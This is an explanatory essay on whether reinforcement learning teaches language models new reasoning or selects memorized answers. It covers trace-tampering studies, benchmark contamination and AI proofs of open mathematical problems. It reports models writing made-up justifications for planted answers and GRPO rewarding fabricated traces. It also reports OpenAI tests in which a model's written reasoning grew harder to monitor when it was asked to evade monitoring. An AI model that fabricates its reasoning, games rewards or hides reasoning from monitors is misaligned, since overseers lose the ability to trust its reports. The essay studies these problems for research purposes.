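The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study has 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. In the study, larger models followed the same pattern as smaller ones, so a moderate increase in size doesn't seem to change the result. The amount of training may matter more. Frontier developers use far more computation for reinforcement learning than these experiments did, and train on many more kinds of task.

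More training could narrow or widen the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell as training continued. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. But Liu and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger training runs would eventually produce a model that surpasses the base model. They also suggest that tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again could provide experience that single answers don't.

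Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither company releases the base models. A developer could run both versions of a model on newly written problems, drawing thousands of samples per problem and checking every step. If Zhang, Neubig and Yue's explanation is right, the trained version should lead at large k mainly on types of problems that were rare in pretraining, and the lead should grow as training moves on to harder problems. If the base model caught up on those problems, the case for selection would be much stronger.

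### What selection is worth

Even if reinforcement learning only selected among solutions the base model could already produce, it would still be very useful. A base model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts leaves someone to find the right answer among 63 wrong ones. Programmers can do this by running tests, but a client with 64 versions of a legal memo has no such check. A trained model that is right most of the time is cheaper to run and far easier to use.

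The difference is greatest on long tasks, where each step depends on the ones before. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% turns a model that almost always fails a 50-step task into one that usually succeeds. On a single-step benchmark, the same gain looks small, and the less reliable model would also reach 99% with two attempts (k = 2). Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the effect on long tasks is usually less extreme. Still, a model could become able to finish much longer tasks without learning to do any single step that its base model couldn't.

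## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward by recalling the answer and writing plausible reasoning to go with it.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied three models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Including a reasoning trace consistently improved the answers, and the models' attention drew substantially on the trace while they wrote the answer. But attention to a trace doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by tampering with the trace, the model's memory, or both.

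### A misleading cue and a false memory

Wang and colleagues tested 11 open reasoning models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Five had learned to reason by imitating R1's traces. The researchers class the other six, from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, as trained by reinforcement learning. They gave each model only questions it normally got right, taken from four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and GPQA.

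The researchers tampered with the trace by letting the model write its usual reasoning, adding a sentence such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and having the model continue from there. They tampered with the memory by fine-tuning the model to associate the question with the wrong answer it already gave the highest probability. The altered model then wrote a new trace and answered.

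One of their questions asks where in the cell the Krebs cycle takes place. The correct answer is A, the mitochondrial matrix, while B is the inner mitochondrial membrane and D is the space between the two membranes. The experiment has four conditions:

| Condition | Cue in the trace | Planted memory | Meaning of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | B | none | B follows the cue |
| Memory only | none | D | D follows the memory |
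| Both, same answer | D | D | D follows either or both |
| Both, different answers | B | D | B follows the cue, D the memory, A neither |

(The paper prints the model's responses only for the unaltered model and the planted memory. The cues here are illustrations.)

Before any tampering, R1-Qwen-7B expressed uncertainty, placed one reaction in the wrong compartment, and answered A. With D planted, it wrote that the cycle takes place between the membranes because most reactions of the electron transport chain do too, which is false. It then wrote that it would double-check, repeated the claim, and answered D.

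Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation, meaning that the model retrieves an answer and then writes a justification for it. The fine-tuning may instead have changed what the model recalls about the Krebs cycle, in which case the trace did lead to the answer, but from a false fact.

The researchers stopped the model after each step of a trace and made it answer immediately. In their examples where the planted answer lost, its score started high and fell as the trace went on, while the original answer's score rose. Where the planted answer won, it led throughout. The first pattern is good evidence that a trace can change an answer. The second is consistent with the trace being a post-hoc explanation, although a false fact recalled at the start would produce much the same pattern.

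### How often each one wins

The clearest figures come from a further test of 400 questions with short free-form answers. Each figure is the share of answers that matched the cue or the planted answer.

| Model | Cue only | Memory only | Both, same answer | Both, different: cue wins | Both, different: memory wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
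| Phi4-mini | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Both kinds of tampering changed answers in all four models, and they had the most effect together. However, the planted memory was surprisingly weak when the models wrote a trace. They gave the planted answer only 10% to 32% of the time on free-form questions with a trace, compared with 88% to 98% on multiple-choice tests without one. The questions differ, but such a large gap suggests that writing a trace often kept the models from giving the planted answer.

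The last two figures in the row for R1-Qwen-7B may be swapped. Oddly, the row shows the model following the planted answer 55% of the time against a competing cue but only 29% of the time without one. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and logic, the same model followed the cue 76% of the time and the planted answer 6% of the time.

Another table in the paper almost certainly contains an error. The researchers paraphrased 50 questions per subject to check that the planted answers persisted. The reported success rates are identical to those for the original wording in all 11 categories, and several, such as 97.5%, are impossible with 50 questions.

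Wang and colleagues show that a planted memory can override reasoning, but a more basic problem is that they don't show how often models rely on memory when nobody has planted anything. In a check for side effects, before any tampering, a model scored 71.3% with a trace and 26.1% without one, when guessing among four options would score 25%. So the model apparently had few correct answers it could retrieve immediately, although a model trained to write traces may also do badly when it isn't allowed to. The trace could also have helped it recall facts, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

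### Subject, size and training

Both the cue and the planted memory changed fewer answers in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that models calculate these answers instead of recalling them, and that they rely more on steps they can check than on an outside hint. Both kinds of tampering also changed fewer answers in larger models than in smaller ones, and larger models were less likely to write a justification for a planted answer.

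Resistance to the cue is hard to interpret. A model that reasons carefully should reject an unsupported claim about what an expert thinks, but a model whose answer didn't depend on its trace would also ignore the cue. The cue is an appeal to authority, so it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the steps of the reasoning. Changing a number or an inference in the middle of the trace would be a better test.

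The distilled models followed cues and planted answers more often than the models trained by reinforcement learning, and wrote more post-hoc explanations. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitation encourages memorization, while reinforcement learning encourages reasoning. But the two groups also differ in their base models and training data. When the researchers tested a remedy, they trained one model in different ways, which gives a cleaner comparison.

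### Rewarding an answer from memory

The remedy addresses a possible flaw in GRPO. If a model reaches the right answer through sound reasoning in two of eight attempts and gets the other six wrong, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73. If it also gets three of those six right by remembering the answer and making up a trace, all five right answers get +0.77. Training then reinforces the sound reasoning less than half as strongly, and reinforces each made-up trace as much as each sound one.

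Wang and colleagues describe this in their abstract as models "hacking" the reward, but in the body of the paper they call it a potential risk. The more cautious wording seems right, because they didn't measure how many rewarded answers came from memory during training.

Their method, forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL), adds a step after each GRPO update that makes the model less likely to give the stored answer directly. It minimizes the loss

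loss = −β · log σ(−r)

where r is the average, over the answer's tokens, of the logarithm of each token's current probability divided by its probability in an earlier copy of the model. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls the strength of the step. Making the answer less likely lowers r and therefore the loss. The penalty applies to the answer straight after the question, while GRPO still rewards the same answer after a trace. FARL is thus supposed to leave reasoning as the only reliable way to earn the reward.

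The researchers trained two distilled models on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions from MMLU. The last two columns show how often the models followed a cue and how often they followed a planted answer when the two indicated different wrong answers.

| Model and training | Mathematics and logic | Other subjects | Cue wins | Planted answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, original | 72.5% | 71.6% | 37.8% | 38.1% |
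| R1-Llama-8B, GRPO | 86.9% | 74.5% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B, FARL | 89.1% | 75.7% | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, original | 76.9% | 69.0% | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 93.2% | 71.2% | 35.6% | 23.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, FARL | 92.4% | 72.4% | 29.5% | 20.1% |

The paper highlights a 22.8% gain for FARL on mathematics and logic over the original R1-Llama-8B, but most of that gain comes from ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO). Compared with GRPO alone, FARL gained 2.2 points for R1-Llama-8B and lost 0.8 for R1-Qwen-7B. The researchers held back only 147 questions in this subject, so if the scores come from those, the 2.2-point gain is about three questions. FARL also gained 1.2 points on other subjects for both models, which is more encouraging, but the paper gives no margins of error.

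FARL makes the models somewhat harder to mislead than GRPO alone does. For R1-Qwen-7B, the paper reports that successful tampering fell by 60.4% overall compared with the original model. But the combined rate fell from 82.1% to 49.6%, a reduction of 39.6%, so the 60.4% seems to be the share that remained.

The table also offers only partial support for the claim that reinforcement learning reduces reliance on memory. For R1-Llama-8B, GRPO lowered the success rates of both the cue and the planted answer. For R1-Qwen-7B, it greatly lowered the cue's success rate but raised the planted answer's from 5.9% to 23.1%. Perhaps the cue had usually overridden the planted answer, which then succeeded more often once the model stopped following the cue.

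Training the models on correct answers without traces, which encourages memorization most directly, was less useful than either of the other methods. It raised R1-Llama-8B's score on mathematics and logic to 78.7% but slightly lowered R1-Qwen-7B's, to 75.8%.

### Looking for a switch inside the model

If a model can take an answer from either its trace or its memory, it must have some mechanism for resolving conflicts between them. Wang and colleagues looked for this mechanism in R1-Llama-8B's attention heads. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's activity whether the tampering would succeed. The most predictive heads were in middle layers 12 to 16.

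They then took mathematics and logic questions on which the altered model had given a planted answer, and copied the activity of the most predictive 5% of heads from the original model into the altered one. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Copying in the other direction produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

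These heads have a large effect, but they may not be a general switch between reasoning and memory. The two versions of the model differ only in the fine-tuning that planted the answers, so copying the original activity back could just undo that fine-tuning, wherever it acted.

To find a more general difference between reasoning and memory, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o score questions by how much reasoning they needed. In four families of small models, the average difference in internal activity between reasoning and memory questions gave a direction that separated the two across subjects and in both English and Chinese. In three of the families, the pattern was very similar in the base model and the version later trained to follow instructions, so it probably formed during pretraining.

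Pushing the base models' activity further in the reasoning direction raised their scores on reasoning questions, but by very different amounts. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma2-9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, while Mistral-7B rose only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On GSM8K, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction improved scores on memory questions. Gemma2-9B, for example, rose from 37.5% to 50.1% on the memory part of MMLU-Pro.

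More reasoning doesn't always help, especially when the model starts from a formula it only half remembers. In one example, LLaMA3-8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave with speed v. It reasoned that the wavelength is a quarter as long and concluded that the speed must be v/4. When the researchers pushed its activity toward memory, it correctly answered that the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency.

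The researchers also collected 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong and on which its activity didn't match the type of question. Correcting the mismatch raised its accuracy on them from zero to 21%. This is weak evidence, because accuracy couldn't fall below zero and almost any disturbance would make some answers right.

Hong and colleagues took their measurements at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and mostly used problems with short answers. The results are fairly good evidence that models process the two kinds of question differently, but they don't show whether an answer at the end of a long reasoning trace depends on that trace.

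Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that recall and reasoning use partly separate circuits. They found parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active on one kind of task and switched them off. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%.

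The study is a reasonable pilot, but it can't establish that the circuits are separate. It has only 60 questions, 30 of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions may not need reasoning. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model can answer from memory. The abstract reports the same pattern in three model families, but the experimental setup describes only Qwen. The abstract also places reasoning in the deeper layers, but the paper lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 out of 28 as consistently specialized for reasoning.

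### Tracing answers to training documents

A model may answer a question by remembering a method and applying it to new numbers. Experiments that treat memory and reasoning as alternatives leave out this possibility. The best evidence for it comes from Ruis and colleagues, who traced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to documents in their pretraining data.

The exact way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation:

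influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how the model's loss on the document responds to small changes in the weights, and ∇f describes how the log-probability of the model's answer responds to the same changes. H describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. A document gets a high score if learning from it would make the answer more likely. To check the method, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight model and retrained it. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

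The researchers scored the influence of 5 million documents on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. They then searched for each answer in the 500 most influential documents.

For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the rates were 7.4% and zero. Other documents in the sample did contain steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had little influence, so missing data doesn't fully explain the low rates.

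The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For the slope questions, one was a JavaScript function that calculates

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

and uses it to write the equation of a line. Documents with such a procedure, in code or mathematics, ranked among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

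In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. This fits less well with the use of a general method, which should draw on many documents. Ruis and colleagues say the result could be noise. They also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it.

The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so the researchers could have missed rare documents that contain the answers. They consider this unlikely, because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. But the tasks are easy, and the method covers only pretraining, so it can't show whether a frontier model relies on procedures in the same way after extensive reinforcement learning.

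If procedures carry over, teaching them directly should help. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved the later pretraining at several model sizes. This result supports the idea that models can learn to manipulate information separately from learning facts, but it doesn't show where any particular answer came from.

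### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Every test that alters the trace assumes that the trace contains the reasoning, and that assumption is becoming less safe. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks, and partly to its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

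Suppose Astra solves a four-step problem within its layers and then writes a one-line trace. If a researcher corrupts that line and the answer stays the same, Wang and colleagues' approach would suggest that the answer came from memory, even though the model had worked it out. Checking whether the model had worked it out would require access to Astra's internal activity, which outsiders don't have.

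Harder problems should still leave more evidence in the written reasoning, because they need more steps than the model's layers can carry out in a single pass. OpenAI reports that Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

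## Problems whose answers were not in the training data

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming ability, because models had seen some of its problems and solutions in training. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

### A test the models had seen

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each, the model gets a bug report that the project's developers later resolved, along with the code from before the fix. It writes a fix, which has to pass tests the model can't see. The reports, fixes and tests are public, and many AI developers train their models on these projects' code.

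OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one of them, which came from the Django project, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the bug report didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning trace that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems accounted for about six points of its score.

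OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to get each model to produce details that the model could only have learned in training. Other models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description.

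Some examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. One bug report described a login function that queried the database even when the username was missing, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that the developers had added. A good programmer could have written most of that condition from the report alone, though perhaps not the part that also checks for a missing password. Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment word for word, but the comment came from the project's old code, so the model could have seen it without seeing the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash described a bug and gave the exact fix when given only the problem's ID, which is very hard to explain without memorization.

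OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on problems they saw in training. It doesn't say how much better, or how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so we can't subtract the effect from old scores. A model that can recite a fix when prompted may also work it out by reasoning when given the bug.

### Tests that reject correct answers

The audit also found a separate fault that lowers scores. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that the description left out. In one problem, the task is to support Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description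 never mentioned.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no memory of the fixes would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%. Above that level, scores increasingly depend on recall of arbitrary names from the original fixes, so a higher score could come from better memory of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

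### Old and new problems of the same type

If a model does well on old problems because it remembers them, its score should fall on new ones. OpenAI made this comparison with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The new set has 20 serious vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

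| Model | ExploitBench | New set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

Memorization is only one possible cause of the drops of 73 and 61 points. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, and the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Some of the new vulnerabilities may not allow the kind of attack the test requires, so a perfect score may be impossible. The new problems may also be harder, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have matched the two sets for difficulty or scoring. With only 20 vulnerabilities, each is worth five points.

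Testing models whose training data ends at different times would help separate these causes. If memory explains the drop, each model should score lower on vulnerabilities published after its own training data ends. If newer vulnerabilities are harder, every model's score should drop at the same publication date.

The gap between the two models is easier to interpret because both faced the same vulnerabilities. Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, even using the 11.5% figure. The difficulty of the set can't explain the lead, although more recent training data might explain some of it. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have remembered.

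### Familiar problems with changes

Researchers can also make a new problem by changing an old one. In 2024, Apple researchers released GSM-Symbolic, which gives grade-school word problems new names and numbers. Models usually scored lower on the new versions, and much lower when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total, although their size was irrelevant.

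In 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of familiar puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the method. Critics replied that the longest lists of moves exceeded the models' output limits, that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the models could write a short program to produce the moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time, so failing a long puzzle doesn't show that a model is reciting from memory.

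Both studies are out of date, since they tested models from 2025 or earlier. The rise in GraphWalks scores suggests that newer models are much better at carrying out long procedures, but it doesn't show whether an irrelevant remark about kiwis would still mislead them.

### Sixty-eight open problems

An altered problem may still have a familiar solution, whereas an open problem in mathematics has no known solution for a model to remember. Open problems are hard to grade because there is no answer key, so FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses a program to check the proofs.

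The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős on a website, and 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI launched the benchmark. AI systems had already solved several. Bloom had criticized the use of the list as a benchmark because the problems vary so much. Many of those that AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

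For the new benchmark, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the model or grade its work. Another program checks that the model has proved exactly the right statement without adding assumptions.

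In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access. They had programming tools, a computer algebra system, a way to keep notes, and a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

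OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's lower ones and accidentally gave Astra too large a budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded Astra's $405 solution to problem 1. But Astra had planned its work around the larger budget, so it might have done slightly better if it had been given the real limit.

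### How much two solutions show

With so few successes, luck could explain part of the difference between models. If another model had Astra's average success rate of 2.9% on every conjecture, it would still score zero about 13% of the time.

Repeated attempts make the difference more convincing. Epoch AI ran Astra again with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved five conjectures at least once:

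| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, while the four other models failed both. Its advantage on these two problems is therefore probably real. Solving problems 548 and 571 depended more on luck or budget, and a single attempt could easily have failed. Epoch AI also tried 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, without success.

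At $300 per attempt and a success rate of about 3%, a solution costs roughly $10,000. But all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions, because most of the extra money went to problems that Astra never solved.

The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. In May, an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that length came from a deep theorem that the written proof could cite but Lean's standard library didn't yet contain.

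The number of solved problems has since risen quickly. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions come from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The page counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so we can't compare its total with the two problems Astra solved under the benchmark's rules.

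No model Epoch AI had tested by then has a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and all the solutions came after that. Later models may learn the solutions in training, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's cutoff.

### A solution that was already in print

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found existing papers with solutions. Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he didn't know of those papers. *AI and Math State of the Art*, a timeline of AI results in mathematics, concludes that when AI is said to have found a solution, it may only have found a paper.

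Finding a forgotten paper can save a mathematician months of work, but it is retrieval. Checking the proof in Lean wouldn't have exposed the mistake of treating it as new, because a proof copied from an old paper is still valid.

FrontierMath Erdős has the same weakness in principle, since the models it tests can search hundreds of thousands of papers. The risk is much smaller there because specialists have given most of the 68 problems a lot of attention and would probably have noticed a published solution.

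### Prime gaps from 246 to 186

Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, such as 17 and 19, but nobody has proved it. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Others had lowered that bound to 246 by 2014, and it stayed there for 12 years.

The bound then fell several times within days, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). Julia Stadlmann, a mathematician who had worked on the problem for about two years, announced a bound of 240 at the end of August. She published quickly, partly because of reports that OpenAI was working on something similar. Within three days, the company Axiom Math used her ideas in its automated theorem prover and reached 212. OpenAI then published a proof by Astra that lowered the bound to 186.

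The proofs work with patterns of numbers, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6. (The pattern n, n + 2, n + 4 doesn't work, because one number is always a multiple of 3.) They show that for infinitely many values of n, at least two numbers in the pattern are prime. The gap between those primes is at most the pattern's width. Patterns with fewer numbers can be narrower, but it is harder to prove that they contain two primes. The 2014 result needs 50 numbers, and the narrowest usable pattern with 50 numbers has a width of 246. Astra's proof needs only 40, which reduces the width to 186.

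In *Improved short gaps between primes*, OpenAI credits the proof to Astra. The proof uses estimates of how evenly primes are distributed, from Stadlmann and the earlier Polymath 8a collaboration, and adds conditions on how certain numbers factorize. These conditions allow a known method, the multidimensional sieve, to cover more cases.

Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who used Astra on the problem, told Han (2026) in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186* that he doesn't consider 186 a major mathematical breakthrough. In his view, the proof makes fuller use of an existing method but doesn't remove the main obstacle to proving the conjecture for pairs 2 apart. By his account, Astra had reached 240 on August 15, two weeks before Stadlmann's announcement. The final proof still depends on her estimates.

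OpenAI published the 38-page proof with supporting material. Su, a statistician, said in September that number theorists should have the final word on the technical details. Competing results make the bound more plausible but don't verify it. Anthropic announced a bound of 188 on September 3. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that Romyar Sharifi produced by prompting Astra, claims a smaller one.

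### The Riemann hypothesis

A much bigger result followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of primes. It states that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part one-half. A proof tightens the limits on how far the number of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates.

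The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that they had full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent programs checked the logic.

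Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. So most of the original code, which was produced in a few weeks, was unnecessary.

Claude could not have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. How much of the work Claude did is less clear. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge chose which approaches to try, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

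That account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, and Lean can't verify it. Lean also can't show whether Claude would have found the proof without an expert to guide it, or how many other famous problems people have tried and failed to solve with Claude. The Riemann proof is a more impressive discovery than any of Astra's solutions to the 68 Erdős problems, but the Erdős benchmark is therefore a better measure of what a model can do alone.

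### New proofs and known methods

A valid proof of an open problem shows that the model had not stored the complete answer, unless everyone overlooked an earlier solution, but it doesn't show that the methods were new. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from the literature, and toward the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research.

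Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is a good example of recombination. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points.

The proof puts the n points in every possible order. In each order, it counts the points that share an edge with the first one. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and adding up the edges at every point counts each edge twice, so a graph with m edges gives a total of

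2m(n − 1)!

Astra then showed, building up from smaller trees, that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph doesn't contain the tree. Therefore

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways and building up from smaller cases are both standard techniques in this field, but nobody had found this way to combine them in more than 60 years. Astra may well have learned both techniques in training, as the work on procedures in pretraining data suggests, but it still had to find what to count.

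Astra's four proofs of problem 126 seem to use three distinct arguments, and so do its six disproofs of problem 74. This is some evidence against recall, because a model that half remembered one argument would probably repeat it. Adamczewski and Bloom warn, though, that they have examined the proofs only superficially.

Some AI proofs do more than recombine a field's usual tools. Quanta Magazine describes one that used an existing branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

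To test whether a model can invent a method, researchers could train it only on mathematics from before the method existed and see whether the model rediscovers it. That would be expensive, and there may not be enough old text to train a strong model. For now, experts have to study a proof to judge how new it is, which takes much longer than checking that it is correct. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of Astra's five solutions, and expects that establishing how it relates to earlier work will take some time.

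Mathematicians already use some results before they understand the proofs. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that one of OpenAI's recent results had made his research easier, according to Report's *Süni intellekt alimlərin onilliklərdir həll edə bilmədiyi riyazi məsələləri çözür* (2026). He was glad the problem was solved but didn't know whether anyone really understood the proof.
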